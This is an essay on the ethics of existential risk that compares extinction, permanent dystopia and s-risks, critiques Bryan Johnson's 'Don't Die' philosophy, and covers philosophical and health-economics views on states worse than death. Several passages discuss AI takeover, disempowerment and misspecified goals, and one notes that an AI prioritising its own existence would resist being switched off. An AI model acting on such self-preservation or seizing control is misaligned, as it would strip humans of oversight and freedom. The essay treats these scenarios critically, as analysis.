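# Are some outcomes worse than death? "Don't Die" and its alternatives in the ethics of existential risk

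## Dying, losing a good future, and outcomes worse than death

The ethics of existential risk is a field of moral philosophy about how bad the end of humanity and other permanent disasters would be, why, and how much people should give up to prevent them. Much of the disagreement in the field shows up when people ask which of two cases is worse, and why. In one, every human being dies tonight in their sleep. Nobody feels pain or knows it is coming, and no other intelligent life takes humanity's place. In the other, a dictatorship takes over the world and life turns grim for almost everyone. AI technology makes the regime impossible to overthrow, so life stays grim for every later generation.

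Judged by the number of deaths, the painless extinction is worse, because it kills around eight billion people while the dictatorship may kill comparatively few. Judged by what humanity could have become, the two are about equally bad, because neither leaves a realistic chance of a good future. If suffering matters most, the dictatorship is far worse, since nobody suffers after a painless extinction. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. Annabaa (2020) quotes a 2017 Global Priorities Project report that makes a similar point about a long and particularly brutal global tyranny.

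### A life worse than death, a future worse than extinction

The comparison conflates whether a life can be worse than dying for the person living it with whether humanity's future can be worse than extinction.

Torture is the standard example of an outcome worse than death for a person. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering. Its 2017 talk *S-risks* compares dying in a car crash with being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape, and describes the torture as arguably worse. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom (2013) mentions horrible incurable diseases as another candidate, but says that only some theories of value allow for states worse than death.

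The talk also mentions hens in battery cages, whose lives are, on a common view, so bad that it would be better not to create them. This is a slightly different comparison, because whether a life was worth starting depends on the whole life, while whether continuing it is worse than death depends only on what is still to come. Someone who leaves a prison camp after forty terrible years, with twenty good ones ahead, may have a bad life on the whole, but dying at the gate would still be a loss to them.

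Even if some outcomes are worse than death for a person, it doesn't follow that some are worse than extinction for humanity, because a future contains many lives, and some may go well while others go badly. The same talk imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Even if everyone in the suffering quarter would be better off dead, whether the whole universe is worse than an empty one depends on whether happiness in some lives can make up for suffering in others, and people disagree about that.

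A future can also be worse than extinction even if nobody in it would be better off dead. Philosophers who hold a "critical-level" view count a life as improving the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and they subtract any shortfall. If the threshold is 10, a future of a billion brief, happy lives worth 6 each has a value of minus four billion, even though everyone in it is glad to be alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, make the same point about happy but very short-lived beings. Effects on other species can have a similar result. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that some people think early human extinction would be a net good because of what humans do to animals. One can believe that without believing that any human life is worse than death.

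### A scale for futures

We can place futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. They use gambles to measure the distances between futures. If a 50–50 gamble between a near-best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of some other future, then the near-best future is more than twice as good as that other one.

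The same method gives a meaning to the other points on the line:

- A mediocre future sits at 0.1. A guarantee of it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.
- A future of mass suffering sits below 0, which means that certain extinction would be better than getting it.

The terrible future's distance below 0 depends on what chance of the best future would make the risk of the terrible one just worth taking. If this break-even chance is 50%, the terrible future is at −1, because half of 1 plus half of −1 is 0. In general, a break-even chance of *p* puts it at −*p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who would need a 99% chance of the best future to accept a 1% chance of the terrible one places the terrible one at −99. The method therefore allows the bad end of the line to be much longer than the good end.

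People often confuse two claims. One is that an outcome is worse than extinction, which puts it below 0 on the line. The other is that an outcome forgoes more value than people usually notice, because it is at 0.1 and could have been at 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill list a range of moral outlooks, from religious conservatism to socialism, whose followers have reason to see the present world as a moral catastrophe. They add that this does not commit anyone to thinking that a world like today's would be worse than no world. A world with a low score could also be a pleasant place to live. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one commenter warns against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren or hollow. The present world with all its harm and pain removed might be such a future.

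Whether a future is merely poor or worse than extinction affects which policies are worth adopting. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and a policy lowers its chance by ten percentage points. The policy produces a small expected gain of 0.01 if the future it makes possible has a value of 0.1, but an expected loss of 0.1 if that future has a value of −1.

Nobody knows which future survival would bring, so we have to average over the possibilities, and both claims affect that average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, and that survival has a 90% chance of leading to a tolerable future worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −1. The average is −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. If the best feasible future replaced the tolerable one, the average would rise to 0.8. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) multiplies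 the chance of Surviving by the value of Flourishing and mostly sets negative futures aside. The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors running only from 0 to 1 leave out futures of negative value, which humanity could easily produce.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and s-risk

Extinction is the end of humanity with no successors that carry on what mattered about it, as would happen if a pandemic killed everyone. Greaves reaches a similar definition by rejecting simpler ones, such as "the end of the human species". One problem with that definition is that the laws of physics make the end of the species inevitable, so the worry has to be about an early end. Another is that it would be no cause for alarm if our descendants evolved into a different species but were as intelligent and as capable of feeling as people are now.

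A harder case is what Salon (2023) calls "normative extinction", a future in which humanity has successors but they lack some quality they ought to have. If that quality was what mattered about humanity, this is extinction in the sense above. Salon also complains that some futurists do not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* itself continues. That complaint seems strongest where the successors take over by force, because if they killed everyone, eight billion people would be dead however admirable the successors were.

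An existential catastrophe, under a definition that goes back to Bostrom, is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Greaves's examples without extinction include a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence living, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. The loss doesn't have to be certain to count as permanent. Greaves also counts the takeover of the world by a dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out, because it moves so much probability from very good futures to very bad ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, classes a regime that ends with humanity's prospects still intact as a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe.

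An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. For example, a surveillance technology that could keep a world dictatorship in power forever poses an existential risk even if it never kills anyone.

An s-risk is a risk of far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk talk gives the example of an AI that pursues a goal such as making paperclips and causes suffering that nobody intended, because it runs enormous numbers of sentient "worker" programs that learn through something like pain.

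An s-risk can involve a future whose value is above 0. The universe that is three quarters happy contains suffering on an astronomical scale, but people who think the happiness outweighs it will put that universe well above 0. Such suffering can also end without changing humanity's later prospects. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life goes back to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could be as large as the loss from extinction. She calls the case unrealistic and suggests that requiring permanence would keep attention on the dangers people actually worry about.

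### Lock-in, disempowerment and superintelligence

Lock-in is the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. For example, a decision about the legal rights of digital minds would be locked in if no later generation could reverse it. Lock-in is not bad by definition. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a society under a dictator whom nobody could ever remove might be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted.

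Disempowerment means that people stay alive but permanently lose control over their future, to AI systems or to a small group. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Counting the people alive would not reveal the disaster. The case depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such an AI would be the best scientist, military strategist and negotiator in the world by a wide margin, not just the best chess player.

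### Whose lives count

If a virus made everyone on Earth infertile but did no other damage, everyone now alive would live out their natural lifespan, and humanity would then go extinct.

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, chiefly those already alive. The virus is bad on this view because people lose the children they hoped for, grow old with no one younger to look after them, and perhaps find that their projects have lost their point. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might come to exist also count towards how good an outcome is, so the loss also includes all the good lives that never begin, and this part may be much larger. Bostrom's argument explicitly assumes that the value of a life does not depend on whether it already exists or is yet to come.

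Greaves observes that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, it follows naturally that early extinction is enormously bad. The implications of a person-affecting view are less clear. Many people drawn to such a view also think there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. If they are right, the distant future can only count against survival, since its happy lives add nothing to the case for it. The dictatorship in the opening comparison would then be worse with each generation born into it.

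### Why extinction sits at zero

Putting extinction at 0 is a convention, like the choice of zero on a thermometer. Greaves treats the value of humanity's future as the difference between that future and immediate, painless extinction, and notes that this requires no privileged zero point. Moving the zero would change the number assigned to each future but not the order of the futures, so whether some future is worse than extinction is a real question regardless of where the zero is.

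The benchmark must also be a painless extinction with nothing terrible after it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) stresses that outcomes in which humans die out could contain tremendously different amounts of suffering. An AI that wiped out humanity and then filled the galaxy with suffering minds would belong far below 0.

Some people will reject the scale. Anyone who thinks that no prize could justify a gamble on extinction cannot use such gambles to measure anything, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views do not allow for quantities of value at all. Greaves says that people who doubt that extinction is bad would need some other benchmark for catastrophe, but leaves open what it should be.

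Four positions differ on what should come first. Bryan Johnson, the entrepreneur behind "Don't Die", holds that continued existence is the highest value, for a person, for humanity and as a goal for AI. Bostrom and others see extinction as the loss of a future, so the good lives that would never happen matter more to them than the deaths. MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely. People with suffering-focused views, including the researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, would put preventing extreme suffering ahead of securing a happy future.

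## "Don't Die": the case for putting survival first

Bryan Johnson made a fortune by selling an online payments company to PayPal, and he now spends around $2 million a year trying to slow his ageing. Most of the press coverage is about the pills, the sleep scores and the litre of blood plasma he took from his teenage son, but Johnson treats all this as one application of a moral philosophy, "Don't Die", which also covers war, the environment and AI. In Bankless' *Bryan Johnson* (2025), a podcast interview, a host asked Johnson whether the individual's existence or humanity's mattered most, and he said both.

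### From four principles to a highest virtue

In July 2023, Johnson presented the view as four principles: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and don't underestimate aligning with AI (Payton, 2023, *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*). He said nothing else mattered. His novel *Don't Die* came out the same year. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, its narrator, Scribe, spends his last day on Earth thinking about death and free will, in the company of characters such as Cognitive Bias and Self Critical. In a line quoted in *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn’t Die*, the book defends long life as a goal on the ground that people at least understand it and can define it.

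In January 2024 Johnson told the journalist Solana, in *DON'T DIE*, that he had never claimed to seek eternal life. He argued that nobody can really think about eternity, but everyone understands not wanting to die right now. Fortune (2024) reported a month later that he wanted to make death optional for the people he loves as well as himself.

By November 2025 he was making a bigger claim, telling Bankless that existence is "the highest virtue", above profit, status and power. This doesn't follow from the claim that everyone wants to stay alive, because people can want something very much and still rank other things above it. The fourth principle had also changed, to "align AI with don't die". The 2023 wording could mean that people should adapt to AI, whereas the new wording gives AI a goal.

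In 2026 people kept asking Johnson for a reason. *He said he was the world's healthiest man*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Business Times, describes a dinner in autumn 2025 where Ezekiel Emanuel, a former health adviser to the Obama administration who has said he would be content with living to 75, asked Johnson why he wanted to live to 150. Johnson didn't answer at the table, but he later told the reporter that life doesn't need a reason. In October he asked the Telegraph's Cleave (2026), in *'Biohacker' Bryan Johnson*, why he should have to defend the idea that life is good. Many people would agree with him, and would say the same about friendship or knowledge, without being committed to ranking life first.

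By then Johnson had also announced that he had autoimmune gastritis, a disease in which the body attacks the stomach. The diagnosis may be evidence of how much his regime can prevent, but it doesn't affect whether existence is the highest value.

### The argument step by step

Johnson's interviews contain an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone already acts to stay alive, every day. People look both ways before they cross the street, wear seatbelts and throw out mouldy food.
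2. People agree on almost nothing else.
3. Superintelligence will soon change the world so much that no present plan or ideal is a reliable guide to what comes after it.
4. So survival is the one goal that humanity can sensibly share, and the one it should give to AI.

Johnson's own complaint about society contradicts the first two steps. He says that people trade their lives for money and status all the time, and that a person can look both ways while smoking a cigarette. If people already put survival first, they wouldn't need a new philosophy to get them to do it. In an ARK Invest interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Bryan Johnson on human values*, he says people live recklessly because they know death is inevitable. On this account, they would put existence first if they thought they could keep it. That is a prediction about how people would behave in a different world, and wearing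 seatbelts is only weak evidence for it.

For the third step, Johnson imagines asking *Homo erectus*, a million years ago, to predict the future. It might have predicted more foraging and war, but not atoms, radio or antibiotics. People today may be just as badly placed to predict life after superintelligence, so he says the humble thing is to express no preference about that life except to be alive for it.

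But if we know nothing about the future, we also don't know that it will be worth being there for. Humility does support keeping options open, because only survivors can change course later. The value of keeping a choice open until we know more is called option value, and it depends on still having the choice. Suppose, on a scale where extinction is 0, that survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth 1 or a future worth −2, which averages −0.5. If people in the bad future could always end it, the −2 would become 0 and the average would rise to 0.5. If they could end it only with probability *q*, the average would be 0.5 − (1 − *q*), which is above 0 only when *q* is more than 50%. So Johnson's argument from ignorance also depends on an assumption about how much control survivors would have.

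The last step, from people to AI, is the least developed. Johnson suggests that people should practise "Don't Die" as an example to AI, such as by eating better and not killing each other. AI models do learn from what people write and do, but that includes behaviour that kills people, such as war and smoking. Johnson also says that a superintelligence would have only one enemy, entropy, and would try not to die, which is a claim about the AI's own survival. An AI that put its own existence first would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, so "align AI with don't die" could be dangerous advice unless it specifies whose death the AI should prevent.

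### Survival as a minimum in AI safety

Researchers who worry about AI also argue for putting survival first, and they assume much less. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They disagreed about how likely extinction was and what to do about it, but they could all agree that it would be bad.

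"Notkilleveryoneism" is a half-joking name for the same minimum. It spread on social media from about 2022 among people who wanted a term whose meaning nobody could broaden. They thought "AI safety" and "alignment" had come to cover too much, including the problem of chatbots giving offensive answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers can't choose exactly what an AI system will end up wanting, because they grow it through training rather than design it piece by piece. A superintelligence with alien goals would have its own uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and it might also want to stop people from building a rival. Either way, everyone would die, even if the AI hated no one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments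 should agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Other researchers doubt that an AI takeover would kill everyone, and Bostrom has replied that people also die while they wait for superintelligence.

Putting survival first doesn't require existence to be the highest value. Yudkowsky plainly doesn't think survival is enough. His 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile* argued that a future could lose almost all its worth if it lacked just one part of what people care about. Without anything like boredom, for example, a civilisation might repeat a single optimal experience forever. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would settle for a powerful AI that did one crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He meant this as a minimum standard rather than a good outcome, and he still didn't expect anyone to meet it.

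Johnson wants to give AI the goal of "don't die", but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone currently knows how to give a superintelligence any particular goal. If they are right, Johnson's fourth principle assumes that the main problem has already been solved. Johnson told Bankless that Yudkowsky is a friend whose earnestness he appreciates, and that nobody knows yet whether Yudkowsky is right.

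### What survival has in its favour

Almost every other aim, from curing malaria to raising a family, seems to depend on survival. But this doesn't make survival the highest virtue, just as needing oxygen for nearly everything we do doesn't make oxygen the highest virtue. Most aims also require only that somebody survives. If a scientist dies halfway through her work on malaria, her colleagues can still finish it, but nobody could finish it after human extinction. The argument therefore gives humanity a much stronger reason to avoid extinction than it gives each person to put staying alive first.

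Survival is also easier to measure than flourishing. Officials can count deaths, but there is no agreed unit for a good life. This advantage is limited because people usually need to predict survival. Johnson told Solana that his speed of ageing was 0.69, so he got September to December free every year. The figure is an estimate from chemical markers in his body, and it will take decades to find out whether he outlives similar men. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction are even less reliable, since there is no earlier case to check them against.

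Survival also has wide support. Johnson's favourite example is the first month of the COVID pandemic, when country after country shut down to save lives, though he adds that people were soon fighting about shutdowns and vaccines. People seem to agree that mass death is terrible, but not on what to give up to prevent it, and they certainly don't agree that existence comes first. CBN's *Bryan Johnson Can’t Biohack His Way to Eternal Life* replies that the greatest virtue is love, which can mean laying down one's life for one's friends. Emanuel told the New York Times reporter that the point of life is to make the world better for other people. Neither Emanuel nor a Christian who agrees with CBN would welcome a virus that killed everyone, so both could accept survival as a minimum.

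Treating survival as a minimum also avoids imposing one idea of the good. A law against murder, for example, lets a monk and a gambler live as they like. If survival is the highest value, this neutrality disappears, because a climber on a dangerous mountain and a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion are both making a moral mistake. Agreement and neutrality are two of the best reasons to put survival first, and both support survival as a minimum that everyone can accept.

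### Cannon's objections

Johnson told his followers in an email that "Don't Die" is the oldest and most played game in human history. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association who has known Johnson for years, replied in January 2025 with *Don't Die Can Be Good But Thriving Is Always Better*. Cannon (2025) argues that many people have chosen to play a different game, such as parents who die to save their children and soldiers who die to defend their countries.

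Johnson can reply that he never meant "Don't Die" selfishly. He described it to Bankless as a team sport, and even as an "ultimate sacrifice" for the success of the species. On this broad reading, a mother who dies pulling her child out of a river is following the principle, because she is protecting life. But then the principle no longer requires each person to stay alive, and may require some people to die. Johnson also gives no rule for when his four principles conflict, as they do for a soldier who can stop a massacre only by killing.

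The broad reading has more trouble with people who die for something other than saving lives. A dissident may die rather than renounce her beliefs, even though recanting would endanger nobody. We could say that her ideals survive. Cannon points out that people can outlive their bodies in this sense, through their children, their art and the communities they build. Agar, in *What could Bryan Johnson teach us about dying?*, makes a similar point about the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who lives on through the university and the research institution he funded. But if this counts as not dying, "Don't Die" means something like "let what you value continue". That is a sensible aim, but it can't be measured by counting deaths, and people disagree about it as much as they disagree about values. Cannon thinks this aim needs a less confusing name.

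Cannon also says that some things are worse than death. His father died of his third cancer in 1998, aged 47, and Cannon judges that death better than more of the same suffering. Johnson could answer that a cure would have been better than either, which is true and a good reason to fund medicine. But he would then be conceding that staying alive was worth less to Cannon's father than staying alive in good health. A cure also wouldn't prevent suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. Cannon mentions the novel *Altered Carbon*, in which torturers use the technology that defeats death to revive their victims and torture them to death again, without end.

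Cannon's main objection is that survival is a means to thriving, and thriving is what makes survival worth having. Johnson sometimes seems to agree. He told Solana that he arrived at "Don't Die" by imagining what beings in the 25th century would thank the present for, and he was looking for whatever had allowed intelligence to thrive. At other times he treats existence as an end. He asked the Bankless hosts to imagine an existence with nowhere to go, nothing to do and no one to become. When one host said it sounded like jail, Johnson suggested being open-minded enough to try it for a month. But a month is much easier to accept than forever, because the person can leave when it is over.

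Johnson's best reply may be that survival comes first in time, if not in value. If people aren't dead, he told Bankless, they have the luxury of solving their other problems. This keeps the practical advice and drops the claim about the highest virtue. It works only if the way people survive leaves the other problems solvable. The hosts asked what would happen if Vladimir Putin never died. Johnson said this was one of the easier problems, and suggested term limits, regular taxes on wealth and, if necessary, revolt. But an immortal ruler can abolish term limits, and revolts have often had to wait for an old ruler to weaken.

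Cannon's alternative has its own weakness, because it is harder to follow than Johnson's slogan. He defines thriving as achieving one's final goals, whatever they are, and says it is by definition the purpose of all intelligence. A torturer who achieves his goals is thriving in this sense. Cannon accepts that one person's thriving may not be another's and leaves the conflicts to ethics, so telling a government or an AI to promote thriving doesn't yet tell it what to do.

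### An AI told only to prevent deaths

Suppose that developers did learn how to give a superintelligent AI a goal, and that they chose preventing deaths. What the AI could do to people would depend on the exact goal:

- **Minimise the total number of deaths.** Unless the AI can abolish death, everyone alive will die, which makes about 8 billion deaths. At roughly 130 million births a year, there will be another 8 billion people in about sixty years, and they will die too. The AI could prevent those deaths by sterilising everyone. It could also kill everyone tonight, since the total would still be 8 billion.
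- **Maximise the years that people live.** The AI now has a reason to keep people alive, but also a reason to ban mountaineering and alcohol, to confine anyone who takes risks and to force treatment on patients who refuse it. It would have kept Cannon's father going for as long as it could. Years in a coma would count in full.
- **Prevent human extinction.** A few thousand people in a well-stocked bunker would be enough, and the AI could do what it liked with everyone else.
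- **Never kill anyone.** This is a limit on what the AI may do and gives it nothing to achieve. It removes the reason to lock people up for their own safety, but an AI with some other goal could still lock them up for that.

A superintelligence would probably understand what its developers meant, but understanding what people want is different from having a goal that includes it. If the developers are relying on the AI to respect freedom and avoid cruelty, they are relying on values other than survival and should put those values into the goal.

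Johnson's other principles don't obviously rule out an AI that confines everyone, since it could do so without killing anyone or damaging the planet. He also told Bankless that freedom is sacred in the present moral framework but was not always a virtue, and that people in 2500 will remember this period as the time when humans recognised existence as the highest virtue. If existence outranks freedom, living in a safe prison is better than living in danger outside it.

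He is more cautious about his own body. In 2024 he told Solana that an algorithm took better care of him than he could, but in October 2026 he told Mills that he would never trust his health to an AI (Mills 2026, *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*). The two remarks may be consistent, because he built the algorithm with a team of about thirty health professionals who checked the results. If an AI were in charge of keeping everyone alive, there might be nobody able to check it.

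Johnson's website describes the aim as the freedom to exist for as long as we choose, according to Vesti.bg's *Биохакерът Брайън Джонсън*, a Bulgarian report on the Telegraph interview. This would rule out the prison. An AI with that goal would try to cure ageing for anyone who wanted the cure, but it would also have to let people take risks, refuse treatment and die if they chose to. An AI that ranked existence highest would have a reason to prevent those choices.

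## Whether death is the worst thing that can happen to a person

A patient who refuses life-saving treatment may believe that staying alive would be worse for them than dying. Whether they can be right depends on what, if anything, makes death bad for the person who dies. One ancient view is that death is not bad for that person at all.

### Epicurus and the deprivation account

Epicurus, who taught philosophy in Athens around 300 BC, argued that death isn't bad for the person who dies. He thought that only what a person feels can be good or bad for them, and the dead feel nothing. He also argued that death can't harm us before it happens, and that afterwards we no longer exist to be harmed. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added that nobody minds having missed the time before their birth, so nobody should mind missing the time after their death.

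If Epicurus is right, death can't be the worst thing that happens to a person, because it isn't bad for them at all. A toothache would be worse for someone than a painless death at 25. Few people believe that, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why in his essay "Death" (1970). He defended what philosophers now call the deprivation account, which says that death is bad for a person because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had.

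Nagel argued that people can suffer misfortunes they never feel. If a man's friends betray him behind his back, something bad has happened to him even if he never finds out. If a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, he has lost a great deal, although he doesn't mind. Nagel replied to Lucretius that someone who dies at 25 could have lived longer, but couldn't have been born much earlier and still been the same person, so only the time after death is time the person has lost.

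On this account, we measure how bad a death is by comparing the life that ends with the life the person would otherwise have had. Suppose we score each year by how well it goes, with 0 for a year that is no better or worse for the person than not existing. A car kills a woman of 40 who would have lived to 80, with every year scoring 5. She loses 40 years at 5 points each, a total of 200.

Suppose a man of 70 has a progressive illness and ten years left. The next two years would be worth 3 each and the following eight −2 each, so his remaining life would total 6 − 16 = −10. If he dies in his sleep tonight, he avoids years that are bad on balance, so the deprivation account implies that his death is good for him. Dying at 72 would be better still, because he would keep the two good years. If the eight bad years were worth −20 each, the total would be −154, and there is no obvious limit to how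 low it could go. Cannon's judgement about his father's last illness has the same form.

This is only a claim about what is good for the man. It doesn't imply that anyone else is permitted to kill him, and it depends on a forecast that his doctors could get wrong.

### Is being alive good in itself?

Nagel would not have accepted this sum as it stands. He thought that if we set aside everything that makes experience pleasant or unpleasant, what remains is "emphatically positive", so life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones.

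We can add this to the example as a bonus for each year of experience. With a bonus of 1 a year, the sick man's remaining ten years total 0, and with a larger bonus, dying tonight is a loss for him. But if the bad years are worth −20 each, the bonus would have to exceed 15.4 a year. With a fixed bonus, fewer lives are worse than death, but some still can be. Nagel also attached the value to experience rather than bodily survival. He thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking.

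People who appeal to the sanctity of life may mean either a rule about killing or a claim about life's value. The Catholic Church, for example, forbids euthanasia but lets patients refuse treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits. Someone can accept this ban and still think a dying patient would be better off dead, just as one can think all theft is wrong without thinking it always leaves the victim worse off.

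The claim about value is much stronger. Immanuel Jakobovits, Chief Rabbi in Britain until 1991, argued that human life has infinite value, so any part of it, even an hour, is worth as much as seventy years. If so, no amount of suffering could make death better. But this view makes it hard to explain why dying at 20 is a greater loss than dying at 90, which the deprivation account explains easily. A defender could reply that doctors should treat every life as infinitely valuable without comparing the losses. That is a reasonable rule for doctors, but it doesn't settle whether some patients would be better off dead, so it isn't enough to support Johnson's view that existence ranks above everything else.

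### Williams on endless life

Even a healthy life might stop being worth living if it went on long enough. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued this in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. As Williams tells the story, Elina Makropulos has been 42 for three hundred years thanks to an elixir of life. Everything bores her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

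Williams agreed with Nagel that death is usually bad. We have some desires only on the assumption that we will be alive, such as wanting dinner tonight. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give us a reason to stay alive, and Williams called these "categorical" desires. Death is bad for people who have them because it stops them from getting what they want.

He thought an endless life would use up these desires. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a person like her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing, she may never be bored, but the woman alive in a thousand years will care about things that mean nothing to Elina now, so it is unclear why Elina should want to go on living for that woman's sake.

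John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that only some pleasures run out. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can do it may have no reason to climb it again. But people return to music, good food, sex, prayer and old friends for decades, and these might stay good forever if they were varied and spaced out. Gradual change in what a person cares about also seems less of a problem than Williams thought, since a 20-year-old has good reason to want to be alive at 70 even though she will probably care about different things by then.

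Fischer's examples come from lives of under a century, so they are weak evidence about what the ten-thousandth year would be like, and Williams's evidence comes from a play. Even if Williams was right, that would not show that death at 80 or 150 comes at a good time. His argument gives people a reason to want the option of dying, which Elina had because she could stop taking the elixir. It therefore fits well with Johnson's stated aim of existing for as long as we choose, but badly with the idea that existence always comes first.

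### Measuring states worse than death

Health services have to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, so they need a common unit. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health. To count QALYs, economists multiply the years spent in a state of health by the value of that state. In *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) describe a scale on which full health is 1, being dead is 0 and anything below 0 is worse than being dead. Ten years at 0.6 make 6 QALYs, and ten years at −0.2 make −2. This is the same kind of sum as the one for the man of 70, but it covers only health.

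The values come from interviews with the public. In the basic method, called the time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in some worse state. Someone who answers eight gives the state a value of 0.8. The method fails when people would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state, because they have no healthy years left to give up.

Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *A uniform Time Trade Off method*, tested a solution that gives people some healthy years to trade first. In its simplest form, the interviewer describes a life with ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and then death. The other option is *x* healthy years and then death. The interviewer varies *x* until the person finds the two equally good. Taking away the ten healthy years at the start gives the state a value of (*x* − 10)/10:

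| Healthy years that seem equally good (*x*) | Value of the state | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.6 | The ten bad years are worth six healthy ones |
| 10 | 0 | The bad years add nothing and take nothing away |
| 6 | −0.4 | The person would give up four healthy years to avoid the bad ones |
| 0 | −1 | The person would rather die now than have ten healthy years and then the bad ones |

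In this set-up, the value can't fall below −1, because *x* can't fall below 0. More generally, with *L* healthy years before *t* years in the state, the lowest possible value is −*L*/*t*, so a longer healthy period allows lower values. Devlin and colleagues interviewed 109 people using fifteen healthy years followed by ten bad ones, so the limit was −1.5. When someone had given up all fifteen healthy years, the interviewer offered twenty healthy years followed by five bad ones. Devlin and colleagues recorded a value of −4 for anyone who still preferred to die immediately.

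They see no theoretical reason to stop at −1, and they suggest that a short period of torture might be bad enough to make someone wish they had never been born. In later work, Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues found that under 5% of participants had preferences too extreme for any version of the method to capture.

### The worst state in the UK value set

The EQ-5D is a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each, which makes 3,125 possible health states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) bases its values for these states on 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of UK adults. The interviews covered 102 of the states, and the values for the rest come from a statistical model.

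The lowest value is −0.567, for the state with extreme problems in all five areas, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, the society that publishes the journal. On the lead-time formula, this corresponds to an *x* of 4.33, so the average judgement amounts to giving up more than five and a half healthy years to avoid ten years in that state. Interviewers can't record values below −1, and the researchers planned their model to allow for some people's true values being lower.

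Earlier sets differ in how many states fall below 0 and by how much. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, give a lowest value of −0.594 for the older UK set, which has three levels of severity and uses interviews from the early 1990s. A 2018 English set for the five-level version had a lowest value of −0.285. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that 5.1% of states in the English set were worse than dead, compared with over a third in the older one.

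NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, declined to use the English set because independent reviewers doubted the quality of its data. Critics had complained that many answers fell on easy values such as −1, 0 and 1, and that interviewers made little use of the task for states worse than dead. The results therefore do not show that people became more tolerant of extreme illness and then changed their minds.

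The older set has its own problem with states worse than dead. Interviewers asked people to compare immediate death with some years in the bad state followed by *x* healthy years, for a total of ten years. The value was −*x*/(10 − *x*). Someone who needed four healthy years to make up for six bad ones gave the state a value of −0.67. Someone who needed nine years and nine months to make up for three months gave it −39. Researchers then rescaled all the negative values to a range that ended at −1. The lowest values in the old and new sets are therefore similar partly because of the arithmetic researchers chose. All three sets put the worst state below 0, but their estimates of how far below are much less reliable.

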